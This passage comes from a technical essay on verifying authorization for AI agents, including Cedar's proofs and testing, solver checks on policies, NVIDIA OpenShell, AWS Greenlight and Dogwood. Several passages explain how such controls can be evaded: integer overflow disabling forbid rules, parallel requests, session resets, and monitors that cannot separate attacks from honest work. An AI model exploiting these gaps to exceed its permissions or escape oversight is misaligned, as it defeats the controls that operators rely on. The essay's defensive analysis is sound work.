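The longest proof concerns the validator. Suppose policy C contains the misspelling *context.totl*. The evaluator finds no such attribute and stops with an error. The validator catches the misspelling before evaluation by comparing the policy with a schema, which lists the entity types, the actions, and the attributes each request carries. It also rejects a comparison between a number and text. If the schema marks *total* as optional, a policy may read it only after checking it is present, as in `context has total &&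 context.total > 400`.

Cedar's Lean documentation gives the current soundness theorem. Suppose the validator accepts the policies, and both the request and the entity data conform to the schema. Evaluating any of the policies then gives true or false, or one of three errors:

- an entity is missing from the data;
- an extension function fails, for example on an invalid IP address;
- an arithmetic result is too large or too small for Cedar's integers.

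The theorem rules out type mismatches and reads of absent attributes at run time. The proof handles each form of expression in turn. For `a && b`, it assumes that the claim holds for `a` and `b` separately. Cedar evaluates `b` only if `a` is true, which means the attributes that `a` checked for are present and `b` can safely read them.

Disselkoen and colleagues report 5,714 lines of proof, of which 4,686 are for the validator and 347 are for the evaluator and authorizer. All four bugs that they found through proof were in the validator, where people had missed them. Careful reading would probably catch most errors in the decision rule because it is so short, but the validator's type system has many interacting cases.

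### Why errors and missing facts need their own theorems

Cedar's authorizer skips any policy whose evaluation ends in an error. Suppose the shop has already refunded $480 and the harness omits *total* from the context for refund(D, $40). Policy A matches. Policy C ends in an error, so the authorizer skips it and, with no matching forbid, returns Allow. The shop has now refunded $520. The engine followed Cedar's semantics, so a proof of engine correctness would not reveal the problem.

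Skipping a permit policy can turn an allow into a denial, which is usually safe, but skipping a forbid policy can turn a denial into an allow. Validation prevents the failure above if the schema requires *total* and the harness checks every request against the schema before authorization.

The remaining three errors can still disable a forbid policy. If the amount is the largest 64-bit integer, adding it to a *total* of $80 overflows, and the engine skips policy C. Policy A doesn't match such an amount, so a payment would still need a manager's approval, but a looser permit could make the overflow dangerous. It seems better to keep policy C and use the engine's diagnostics than to move the daily limit into both permit policies. Moving the limit would make an error lead to a denial, but somebody might later add a third permit and forget the limit. According to Cedar's documentation of the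 authorization algorithm, each response identifies every policy that ended in an error, so the harness can fail closed by refusing the action whenever a response lists one.

Some missing facts cause no error. If another policy forbids refunds on orders in a group called "disputed" and the harness does not load the data for order 1182, the membership test evaluates to false and the refund goes ahead. Cedar's documentation describes level validation, which restricts the entity data a policy can depend on to what a fixed loading procedure will collect. A Lean theorem shows that authorization gives the same response with the data loaded to the validated level as with all of it. The theorem takes the full data as given, so it does not help if the shop's database never recorded that the order was disputed.

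The engine can sometimes decide before it has all the data. Cedar's theorems on partial authorization show that a forbid policy that matches on partial data will also be among the policies that determine the full decision. The harness can therefore refuse the refund without looking up the remaining data, provided the partial data is consistent with the full data.

### Termination

A theorem of the form "if the engine returns a verdict, the verdict is right" holds trivially for a program that never returns. A harness that fails closed would refuse the refund when the engine times out, but an attacker who found an input that makes the engine hang could use it to block refunds for everybody.

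Lean accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that it terminates. While writing this proof for the validator, Disselkoen and colleagues found that their definition could run forever. Their random tests had missed the bug because the tests were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it.

Termination doesn't limit how long the engine takes. According to Cedar's security documentation, the specification sets no maximum size for policies, schemas or requests, and leaves such limits to the service that accepts them. In an agent, the model generates part of the request. For example, Strands Agents' *CedarAuthorization*, which evaluates Cedar policies before each tool call, puts the tool's arguments in the request's context. The harness should therefore reject oversized arguments before calling the engine.

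### Testing the Rust program against the model

AWS's production engine for Cedar is written in Rust. In the 2024 count it had 15,693 lines, compared with 1,673 for the Lean models, partly because it includes optimizations, helpful error messages and a parser, which the models lack. The team's method, which it calls verification-guided development, is to prove properties of the Lean model and then use differential random testing to look for inputs on which the Rust program and the model disagree.

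The team's main generator creates a schema first, then entity data that conforms to it, and then policies and requests that use those entities. If these were generated independently, most policies would refer to attributes that don't exist, and the test would mainly exercise the error handling. Both programs process the generated inputs, and any difference in their outputs means that at least one of them is wrong. The tests run for six hours a day on each target and usually cover millions of inputs.

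Many of those inputs were still uninteresting. In a typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator for other kinds of expression, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

By early 2024, random testing had found 21 bugs:

| What the test checked | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers give the same result | 6 |
| Rust and Lean validators give the same result | 4 |
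| Printing a policy and parsing it again returns the same policy | 6 |
| Formatting a policy does not change it | 2 |
| Policies that pass validation cause no type errors | 3 |

Only ten of these bugs came from comparing Rust with Lean. The others came from testing properties directly on the Rust code, which also works for parts that have no Lean model. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) gives a higher count for differential testing, 25 bugs, from when the model was still in Dafny.

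At least one disagreement came from a fault in the Lean model, which rejected "::", a valid abbreviation in IPv6 addresses. The theorems about allow and deny still held because they did not concern address parsing. In another case, the Rust program accepted octal (base-eight) numbers in IPv4 addresses and the model did not. Such a difference could matter for Rule 4, which stops data leaving the company. An engine that reads 012.0.0.5 as octal treats it as the internal address 10.0.0.5. If the network library ignores the leading zero, it sends the data to 12.0.0.5, which is outside the company.

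Testing also missed bugs. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine, including an incorrect Rust implementation of `in`, the group membership operator. The generators never produced an input that exposed it. A wrong answer from `in` can change a verdict, so a proof about the Rust program would have ruled out this kind of failure.

The gap between model and program remained in later accounts. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software projects, accepted Cedar in October 2025. The CNCF page describes the language specification as verified and the Rust implementation as tested against it. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the same arrangement for a newer AWS service that analyses Cedar policies. Torlak proved the analyses correct in Lean, developers ported them to Rust, and daily random tests compare the two versions.

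The developers have since added dates and durations to Cedar. Updating the language's Lean definition and proofs took 950 lines and 26 person-days, part of which went into resolving ambiguities in the proposal. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several independent programs that recheck the proofs and accept the complete export of 15.9 million lines, the fastest in under ten seconds.

### Running verified code directly

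The obvious way to close the gap is to deploy the Lean definition itself, and Cedar's is fast enough. During differential testing, the median request took 6 microseconds in Lean and 10 in Rust, although the Rust program does more work on diagnostics. Both times are negligible compared with a call to a language model.

Disselkoen and colleagues rejected this option for practical reasons. Few developers know Lean, and it lacks many useful libraries. Lean also compiles to C, so an engineer investigating a production failure might have to trace generated C code back to its Lean source. A bug in the Lean compiler could introduce memory errors that Rust is designed to prevent. The compression-library experiment showed that this concern is realistic when it exposed the flaw in Lean's runtime.

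They also considered proving the Rust code correct, but in 2024 the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library and supported only certain styles of code.

AWS took a third route for a different engine, which authorizes requests to its own cloud services more than a billion times per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how the company replaced the old Java engine over four years. The team wrote a simple specification and an efficient implementation in Dafny, and proved that, for every input, each method of the implementation returns the same result as the corresponding function in the specification. A custom compiler then translated the implementation into Java.

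Running a specification directly can be risky, as the wildcard matcher shows. The matcher tests whether a text fits a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg". Its specification is short and easy to read, but the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the input, which an attacker could exploit. The verified implementation needs only quadratic time, but it is 220 lines long, and about half of those lines are there only to support the proof.

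| Route | What the proof covers | What rests on tests or trust | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar in Rust | Properties of the Lean model | Agreement between Rust and Lean, the parser, the Rust compiler | 10 µs median |
| Cedar's Lean model run directly | The same properties, for the code that runs | Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler, the parser | 6 µs median |
| AWS's service engine, Dafny to Java | The implementation matches its specification on every input | Dafny's verifier, the custom compiler, assumed behaviour of Java libraries | Three times as fast as the old engine |

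The Dafny proofs were hard to maintain. Changes to unrelated code or tools often broke them, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. To make the proofs for string processing more stable, the team expanded that module from 800 lines to 1,200, of which 1,100 were proof. The Cedar team also started with Dafny. In its proposal to move to Lean, the Cedar team explained that Dafny's automation suited basic properties of the authorizer but was less helpful for harder proofs such as validator soundness.

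Although AWS had a proof covering every input, it ran the new engine alongside the old one on live traffic before switching over. This exposed seven mismatches, all because the specification did not correctly describe what the old engine did. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

If such a test finds no disagreement in *n* independent samples, then with 95% confidence the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 10¹⁵. At a billion requests per second, the engine handles about 3 × 10¹⁶ a year, so the test alone can't rule out up to roughly 95 wrong decisions annually. Real requests are also far from independent, which weakens the bound, and an attacker will send unusual ones. The proof covers those too, as long as the specification is right.

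For the refund agent, the Lean model is fast enough to run alongside the Rust engine on every request. The harness would pay only if both returned Allow. This would add a few microseconds, and a bug like the one in `in` could cause a wrong payment only if the Lean model had the same bug. Both engines would still depend on the same code to parse the policies and build the request, so a mistake there would affect both.

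## Whether the policy says what its owner meant

A customer returns a $500 order, and the refund agent pays her back in five refunds of $100. Rule 1 lets the agent issue refunds of up to $100, so policy A, the Cedar version of that rule, matches each one. The fifth refund brings the day's total to exactly $500, which Rule 3 still permits. The engine has followed Cedar's semantics and every payment has followed an allow, but no human has approved any of the refunds. The manager who wrote Rule 2 expected to approve any $500 payout because she was thinking of the whole order, but her rule applies only to the size of a single refund.

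A policy is correct if it allows what its owner wants to allow and refuses everything else. Nobody can prove this directly, because a proof compares two written statements and the owner's intention is not written down. But a solver can compare the policy with something else the owner has written, such as last week's version or a short list of things that must never happen.

### Four questions about a policy

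The solver treats the request and the facts supplied with it as unknowns, and looks for values that satisfy a condition.

| Question | The solver looks for a request that | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version allow anything the old one refused? | the new version allows and the old one refuses | A rewritten rule exempts approved refunds from the daily limit |
| Do two rules conflict? | matches both a permit and a forbid | A $40 refund when the day's total is $480 |
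| Can a rule ever apply? | matches the rule | None exists for a rule on negative refunds, if amounts must be positive |
| Does the policy ever breach a stated prohibition? | the policy allows and the prohibition covers | A second $100 refund on the same order |

For the first and last questions, the owner hopes for "unsat", which means that no such request exists. For the third, "unsat" means that the rule never applies, probably because somebody wrote it incorrectly.

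A conflict can be intentional. In Cedar a forbid overrides any permit, and the shop wants policies A and C to overlap so that the daily limit can stop small refunds. The overlap is a fault when a forbid covers every request that a permit matches, because the permit then has no effect. We can detect this with a stricter form of the third question, by checking whether deleting the rule would change any verdict. This check also finds redundant rules, such as a new permit for refunds of up to $50, which would match many requests but change no verdicts because policy A already permits them.

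### Finding the second refund

The fourth question exposes the five refunds, provided that somebody writes the right prohibition: without an approval, refunds on one order may not exceed $100 altogether. This refers to a number that the policy never uses, the amount already refunded on the order, which we can call *order_total*. The formula for the solver is then:

```
    1 ≤ amount ≤ 10,000                  (amounts the tool accepts)
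and order_total ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ total ≤ 500  (possible values of the facts)
and (amount ≤ 100 or approved)           (policy A or B permits the refund)
and total + amount ≤ 500                 (policy C does not forbid it)
and not approved                         (the prohibition applies)
and order_total + amount > 100           (the refund breaches it)
```

The fifth line makes *approved* false, so the third line can hold only if *amount* is at most 100. If *amount* is 100, the last line requires *order_total* to be at least 1, and the fourth requires *total* to be at most 400. Setting both to 100 satisfies every line. This counterexample is the second of the five refunds, so the solver finds the fault without constructing the whole sequence.

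To repair policy A, the manager changes its condition to *order_total* + *amount* ≤ 100. The formula now requires the same sum to be both at most 100 and greater than 100, so the solver returns "unsat". The revised policy satisfies the prohibition for all values of the unknowns.

The repair can also block a refund that the old policy allowed. Suppose the manager approves a $300 refund on order B, and the next day the customer asks for $20 more because a cable was missing. The new policy refuses the $20 because *order_total* is already 300. The reverse comparison, which looks for requests that the old policy allowed and the new one refuses, would reveal this case, but only the manager can say whether she wants the refund refused.

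The proof takes *order_total* as given and doesn't show that the harness computes it correctly. The same applies to the records that the engine in *ActGov* consults. A solver could treat the records' contents as further unknowns, but it couldn't check whether they are accurate.

### Checking rewritten rules in CEL

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a tool that answers such questions about CEL, the Common Expression Language, which engineers use to write short conditions for access rules. Google also uses CEL for agents. For example, Google Cloud's *CEL attributes for IAM Unified Access Policies* includes a condition for its Agent Gateway that tests whether a requested destination's path starts with "/v1/statements".

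In one example from the announcement, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low or a high network port, one of the numbered channels on which computers accept connections. He writes `request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`, where `||` means "or". To check whether this always holds, the tool uses the solver Z3 to search for a port that makes it false. Such a port must be greater than 80 and at most 1024, and Z3 returns 81. The rule leaves out all 944 ports from 81 to 1024, including 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Tests with ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all have passed. The engineer has to understand why port 81 fails, because if he only adds an exception for it, Z3 can return 82.

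Another example compares two versions of a rule. The original allows ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent shortens it and omits a pair of parentheses. Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new version also allows port 443 outside production, and the tool reports that case. The same mistake could occur in the refund policy, whose condition is (*approved* or *amount* ≤ 100) and *total* + *amount* ≤ 500. Without the parentheses, an approved refund of $900 would pass regardless of the daily limit.

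For longer policies, the engineer lists assumptions and assertions, and the tool tries to prove that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do. Google's example assumes that nobody has approved the request and that the requester is not an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses the request. The tool finds a request that the policy allows, for a privileged workload in production, because an earlier rule allows such workloads without checking for approval.

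The tool returns a third answer, "Inconclusive", when a possible violation depends on a custom function that the tool cannot express in logic. Google says this keeps false alarms from stopping a team's automated checks, and that every violation the tool reports is real. But an inconclusive result proves nothing about the change, so a team that wants to fail closed should have a person read the change first. The tool also limits how deeply it explores nested data, to keep the solver from running forever, so a "Verified" result presumably doesn't cover data nested beyond that limit.

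The translation of the policy into logic must also be correct. Suppose a translator for Cedar treats amounts as whole numbers that never overflow. The solver will then report that policy C forbids every refund that takes the total above $500. But the real engine skips policy C when the sum overflows, so policy B would allow an enormous refund that the harness had marked as approved. Torlak therefore proves two translations correct, from policies into formulas and from the solver's answers back into concrete requests.

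### When an agent asks for more access

An owner can study each change to her policy if she makes only two a year, but an agent that works for days may need new permissions every hour. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents formal methods as a way to reason about such changes in OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents.

According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, after OpenShell denies a network request, the agent can submit a draft rule that would allow it. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft, and OpenShell loads an approved rule into the running sandbox. The developer approves the rule itself, and the agent's explanation is only supporting context, because a compromised or confused agent can understate what its change would permit, according to a proposal in the OpenShell repository. The proposal also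 argues that developers should not have to review every draft by hand, and that a language model should not decide alone. The prover would work out what each draft adds to the agent's access, and OpenShell would interrupt the developer only when a draft adds something it tracks.

According to NVIDIA, the prover either shows that the modelled permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator or identifies an action that exceeds it. This is the prohibition question again, with everything outside the boundary prohibited. An early version in the OpenShell repository used Z3 to check whether data could leak out of the sandbox and whether the agent could get around a restriction on writing. A policy failed if the check found any risk that the team had not listed as accepted.

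The prover needs descriptions of what programs can do. The early version came with descriptions of 17 programs (including git and curl), one web service (GitHub) and one type of credential. These descriptions belong to the trusted base. If the entry for git omitted its ability to upload changes, the prover could pass a policy that gives the agent write access. The list of accepted risks needs similar care, since a path that is harmless for one task may be dangerous for another.

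Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports a trial in which an AI reviewer decided whether to approve proposals. In ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours, agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which was malformed and contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it became active, and no agent wrote to the repository.

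The article does not identify which check rejected the malformed proposal. It may have been the prover, but an ordinary format check might have been enough. The trial is therefore some evidence for putting deterministic software after an AI reviewer, but almost none for using a solver there. The reviewer made one error in 416 decisions, or 0.24%, but the data are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.3%. The most important rate is the share of dangerous proposals that the reviewer approves, which these figures do not measure. Even so, a persistent agent obtained one wrong approval in a total of nine hours of sessions.

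AWS has built similar analysis into Greenlight, a service in preview that checks each tool call against approved policies. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, it uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and to look for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. OpenShell's prover instead compares the rules with an operator's boundary, and the CEL tool compares them with whatever condition the engineer writes. That makes the CEL tool the most flexible of the three, but it also finds the least when the engineer doesn't know which conditions to check.

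Greenlight also helps with the opposite mistake, a policy that refuses too much. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. This check covers only those cases, so it can't show that the policy will allow every legitimate refund in future. But an owner who sees forty of last week's ordinary refunds on the list will notice that something is wrong.

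### Translating written rules into code

Few owners write their rules in Cedar or CEL. LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. In Greenlight, a language model drafts rules from such documents and from logs of earlier tool calls, and people approve the drafts. Logs are a risky source because if they contain the five $100 refunds, a model could treat these as normal and write a rule that permits them.

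Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, test a pipeline that translates written rules into Cedar. It works in four stages:

1. Ordinary code generates a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy document, and writes candidate policies.
3. A "hard critic", built on Cedar's own software, checks syntax and conformity to the schema and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It returns errors to the generator up to three times.
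4. A "soft critic" judges whether the policies match the original text. It consists of two passes by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a judge followed by a verifier.

The test case was a synthetic policy of 88 rules for an agent that reads and updates medical records. Hong and colleagues had produced it with the help of GPT-5.2 for an earlier study, and had written enforcement code by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues claim that their pipeline covers more, but give no number. Comments in the published Cedar files refer to 17 numbered clauses, in four of the policy's eight sections. According to the comments, the policy has 56 clauses rather than 88 rules, so we can't compare the 17 clauses with Hong's 23 rules. The other four sections cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and its clinical reasoning, which rules about tool calls can't express.

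For the evaluation, the researchers replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-record tasks, through the Cedar engine. The recorded agents used plain web requests, typed tools, or typed tools with Hong's hand-written rules. The table separates runs in which the agent tried to change a record from those in which it did not. The figures for the second group come from subtracting one of the paper's tables from another.

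| Recorded runs | With a write: blocked | Without a write: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, plain web requests | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools and Hong's rules | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial tasks, plain web requests | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| Adversarial tasks, typed tools | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial tasks, typed tools and Hong's rules | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

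Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate for runs with writes as the stronger result, but it doesn't show that the blocked writes were unsafe, because the table counts every run that contains a write of any kind. In the ordinary tasks, where nobody was trying to manipulate the agent, Cedar blocked 253 of 259 such runs. A policy that refused all writes would have blocked all 259. The paper also states that Cedar cannot block a run without a write, although its totals imply that Cedar blocked 178 of them in the ordinary tasks alone.

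The policy may still be reasonable. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user to confirm a write first. After a denial, a live agent might ask for confirmation and try again, which a recorded agent can't do. The experiment measured how much of the policy the Cedar rules enforce, but it didn't measure how many patients' records a clinician could still update.

The published rules also show how a translation can go wrong after passing both critics:

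- **Missing facts.** The two confirmation rules read the same recorded fact. If the harness fails to supply it, one rule refuses the write and the other does nothing. Here the first makes up for the second, but several other rules in the set also do nothing when their facts are missing.
- **Stricter than the original.** The written policy tells the agent to confirm whether a duplicate entry is intended. The Cedar rule forbids duplicates outright, and a comment in the file accepts this.
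- **Incomplete lists.** One rule stops the agent from marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for it. It searches the request for "stat", "STAT", "urgent", "asap" and "ASAP". "URGENT" in capitals matches none of these, so it would slip past if the hospital's system ignores case.

A solver could find the last of these immediately if somebody stated the prohibition for every capitalization, but it could not find errors in the Python code that computes Cedar's inputs. Cedar cannot determine whether a date is wrong or whether the user has checked for allergies, so the Python code does this first and passes Cedar a true or false value. For allergies, it searches the user's earlier messages for a pattern that includes the words "checked", "reviewed" and "none". Much of the policy's meaning is therefore in code that the hard critic does not examine.

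In this pipeline, the main check on the translation is another language model from the same family as the one that wrote the rules, so the two may misread a sentence in the same way. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in an early research project by the security engineer Niels Provos. The user writes a "constitution" in plain English and a language model compiles it into rules. A second component generates test scenarios to find gaps and contradictions, a verifier compares the rules with the original intent, and a judge keeps refining them. Test scenarios have an advantage over a judge's general opinion because the user can read "the agent deletes a file in the shared folder: allowed" and object.

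*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof that the policy's code meets a precise specification. The system first questions the user to clarify what she wants and turns her answers into that specification. It then generates the policy as code, tests it and tries to verify it against the specification, revising the code until verification succeeds. At run time it checks each proposed action against the verified policy. The proof covers only the step from specification to code. How well the specification captures what the user meant still depends on the questions she was asked and how well she understood them.

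### Whether a proof only moves the error

If the manager can write a wrong policy, she can also write a wrong specification. Suppose she asks the solver to confirm that no refund above $100 goes out without an approval. The solver will prove this, because the original policies satisfy it. But the customer can still collect five refunds of $100, and the proof makes the manager less likely to look for the problem. One can therefore object that verification merely moves the error from the program into the specification, where people have less practice finding it.

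The manager's specification failed because it repeated the policy's wording. The check misses an error only if the policy and the specification both contain it, so the two should be as independent as possible. It helps to have a different person write the specification, and to write it in terms of the loss the shop wants to prevent, which here is money paid on an order without anybody's approval. Kästner (2026) proposes a systematic way to find such statements. It first uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, to identify hazards in the agent's workflow before anyone writes requirements.

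Few owners will carefully read the clinical policy's hundreds of lines, but a prohibition can be one sentence. *IronCurtain* keeps a few such prohibitions separate from the translated rules, so a mistake by the language model that compiles the rules cannot remove them. Before applying those rules, it denies access to protected files, including the constitution and the audit logs, and rejects any tool it does not recognize.

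Counterexamples help owners who cannot state their intention in advance, because people are often better at judging a case than at writing a rule that covers it. The manager can answer this question without reading a formula: "Order 1182 has already had $100 back. The agent pays another $100 and nobody approves it. Is that acceptable?" But the solver produces a case only when given a property to check, so somebody has to think of checking the order's total. Comparing two versions of a policy avoids this problem because the old version serves as the specification. The comparison catches anything that an agent's rewrite newly allows, but it misses faults that both versions share, such as allowing the five refunds.

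A specification can also hold for a trivial reason. In the CEL tool's format, an assertion only has to hold for requests that meet the assumptions. If the manager assumes a refund above $500 in a system whose schema caps refunds at $500, no request meets the assumption, so any assertion she writes after it is true. A second query can detect this by searching for one request that satisfies all the assumptions. If the result is "unsat", no such request exists and the assertion held trivially. Moon and Varshney checked their generated specifications for the same problem, but missed a case in which a list was always empty.

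Prohibitions alone are also too easy to satisfy, since a policy that refuses everything breaches none of them. The owner therefore needs a few statements of what the policy must allow, such as a $40 refund on a new order when the day's total is zero. For the clinical policy, the corresponding query is a search for a write that passes every rule. A solver would set the confirmation fact to true and probably find one. Checking whether the Python code ever sets that fact to true in a real conversation requires tests in which an agent asks for confirmation and a user gives it.

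## Whether the engine knows enough about earlier steps

The manager's repaired policy forbids an unapproved refund that would take the total refunded on an order above $100. A Cedar engine keeps no record of earlier refunds, so the harness has to compute *order_total* and supply it with each request. If the harness stores too little about earlier steps, a correct engine with a correct policy can still allow a payment that the policy forbids.

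Context completeness means that the decision state holds everything about the past that the policy's verdict depends on. To define it exactly, let *h* be the full history, a list of every event so far, and let *s*(*h*) be the decision state derived from it. Let policy(*h*, *a*) be the verdict that the written rules give on action *a*, given all of *h*.

```
complete:       engine(s(h), a) = policy(h, a)      for every history h and action a
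conservative:   if engine(s(h), a) = allow
                then policy(h, a) = allow           for every history h and action a
```

A conservative state can make the engine refuse an action needlessly but never allow one wrongly. Suppose the harness rounds each refund up to the next $10 before adding it to the total. After five refunds of $91 the stored total is $500, so the engine refuses a further $40, although the shop has paid only $455. *Agenra* is conservative in the same way when it keeps the charge for a failed call, and so is an engine that denies everything.

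Both definitions depend on what *h* contains. If *h* omits the refunds that employees issue directly, the total will be too low even if the state is complete.

### The two proof obligations

The harness doesn't recompute *s*(*h*) from the whole history at every step. It stores a value and changes it after each event, so the proof has two parts:

```
update:    the stored value starts at s(empty history), and
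           update(s(h), e) = s(h followed by e)     for every history h and event e
verdict:   engine(s(h), a) = policy(h, a)           for every history h and action a
```

If the update obligation holds, then by induction the engine stores *s*(*h*) after every history *h*. If the verdict obligation also holds, the engine's answer equals the policy's. For a conservative state, the verdict obligation requires the implication in the definition above instead of equality.

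For Rule 3, which caps a day's refunds at $500, let *s*(*h*) be the sum of all refunds since midnight. An allowed refund of *x* dollars adds *x* to both *s*(*h*) and the stored *total*, midnight resets both to 0, and other events change neither, so the two stay equal. The rule permits a refund if *s*(*h*) plus the amount is at most 500, and the engine makes the same comparison with *total*, so a running total is complete for Rule 3. If the programmer forgets to reset *total* at midnight, it is only conservative, and once it reaches $500 the engine refuses every later refund, even on other days.

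Now suppose the engine stores only the last four refunds and adds them up. After four refunds of $100 the sum is $400, so the engine allows a fifth. After the fifth, the sum of the stored refunds is still $400, so the engine allows a sixth, and it will keep allowing $100 refunds indefinitely.

This state would be incomplete whatever comparison the engine made. After four refunds of $100, Rule 3 permits another $100, and after five it does not. The stored list is the same in both cases, so the engine must return the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. A general way to refute completeness is to find two histories with the same decision state but different correct verdicts. A long enough list would be complete. Every refund is at least $1, so at most 500 fit within the limit, and a list of the last 500 refunds since midnight would be enough. The running total is also complete and requires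 storing only one number.

Completeness also must be rechecked whenever the policy changes. After a $100 refund, *total* is $100 whether the refund was on order A or order B. The original rules treat a further $50 refund on order A the same way in either case, but the manager's repaired policy refuses it only if the earlier refund was also on order A. The state therefore needs a separate sum for each order. The harness cannot clear these sums at midnight, because the customer may request another refund on the same order the next day.

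### Two requests at the same time

The update obligation assumes that events happen in sequence, but parallel requests can overlap. If *total* is $450 and two $50 refund requests arrive together, both can pass even though the state is complete. Each request's check precedes its update, and in four of the six possible orderings, both checks come before either update. If ten $50 requests arrive together, the shop can refund another $500, for a total of $950.

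The recorded total can also be wrong. An update usually reads the total, adds the amount and writes the result back. If both requests read 450 before either writes, both write 500. The shop has then paid $550 while *total* is $500, so an auditor who checks the total afterwards will find nothing wrong.

The check and the update therefore have to be one indivisible step. A lock such as *Agenra*'s ensures this within one process, but not if the shop runs two copies of the harness on separate machines, each with its own *total*. Both copies then need to share a database and update the total with a single command that adds the amount only if the result stays within the limit.

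### Rules over an event history

Somebody has to write the harness code that keeps counters and sets of approvals, and write it correctly. Alternatively, the engine can record events and let the policy refer to them. AWS released a language for this, Dogwood, in August 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood differs from Cedar in that its rules can refer to what the agent has already done.

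According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine records each session's events, and a Dogwood rule can test whether a matching event occurred within a time window, whether a condition has held since some event, or what a count or sum over the window comes to. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes three kinds of event. The engine records a "request" when it authorizes a call, a "response" when the tool returns successfully, and an "error" when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. Adapted from the budget example there and put into plain words, Rule 3 would be:

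```
forbid a refund
    if the amounts of all refund requests in the last 24 hours
    add up to more than 500
```

The sum includes the request under consideration, so the rule compares the sum directly with 500. It covers the last 24 hours, whereas Rule 3 covers a calendar day. This is stricter, because the last 24 hours include all of today's refunds so far and some of yesterday's, except on the 25-hour day when the clocks go back. On that day, a refund ten minutes after midnight and another ten minutes before the next midnight are 24 hours and 40 minutes apart, so the rule would allow $500 each time, given approvals. AWS permits a window of at most 24 hours, so the rule cannot use a longer one, and a Dogwood history cannot supply *order_total* for an order that takes several days to settle.

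Whether a rule sums requests or responses matters when requests run in parallel. A rule that summed responses would miss refunds still in progress, so two simultaneous $50 refunds would both pass when the total was $450. Summing requests avoids this, provided the engine records each request before evaluating the next.

AWS's rule for single-use approvals has to rely on responses. It permits a transfer if an approval completed within the last hour and no transfer has completed since. If it matched requests instead, it would match the transfer under consideration and block it. Two transfers sent together would both pass on one approval, because neither has completed. A payment that goes through but returns an error would also leave the approval usable, since the engine records an error instead of a response. AWS advises developers to wait for the approval's response before sending the transfer.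 For the shop, it seems safer to keep the sets of issued and spent approvals, which change before the payment starts.

### What a session leaves out

A larger limitation is that each history belongs to one session. The caller chooses the session ID, and a new ID starts an empty history. AWS states that a rate limit therefore applies to one session, not to all of a caller's sessions, and adds in its authoring guide that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. If the refund agent opens a session for each conversation, Rule 3 becomes a limit of $500 per conversation.

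One session for the whole shop would fix Rule 3 but make Rule 4 too broad. Rule 4 forbids sending data outside the company once the agent has read an identity document, so reading one customer's document would block messages in every other conversation for a day. The shop could add a conversation number to every call and have Rule 4 match on it, but the harness would have to fill in the number, since a manipulated model could supply a false one.

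Changing a temporal policy also ends the active sessions. The next request in an old session fails with an error, which is safe, but the new session starts with no history. If the manager edits a rule at noon, after the agent has refunded $450, the agent can refund another $500 that afternoon. The effect on Rule 4 is worse, because the engine loses its record of the document while the text may still be in the model's prompt context. A shop that uses Dogwood this way should clear the prompt context whenever it starts a new session.

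Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, treat such resets as a general weakness of agent safeguards. They consider agents that work unattended through many tasks, where each task is a separate run and the safeguard's memory is reset to a fixed starting value before every run. If a safeguard misses 5% of attacks in each run, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in *N* runs is 1 − 0.95^*N*, which exceeds one half by the fourteenth run. They acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption, so their main result does not require it.

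That result concerns what a monitor can observe. If everything the monitor records over all the runs has the same probability distribution under an attack as under honest work, then any monitor with those records raises the alarm equally often in both cases, however capable it is. In the shop, a monitor that records amounts but not order numbers cannot distinguish five $100 refunds on one order from five on different orders. Recording the order number would help, but using a larger model would not. Identical distributions under attack and honest work are the probabilistic counterpart of two histories with the same state and different verdicts.

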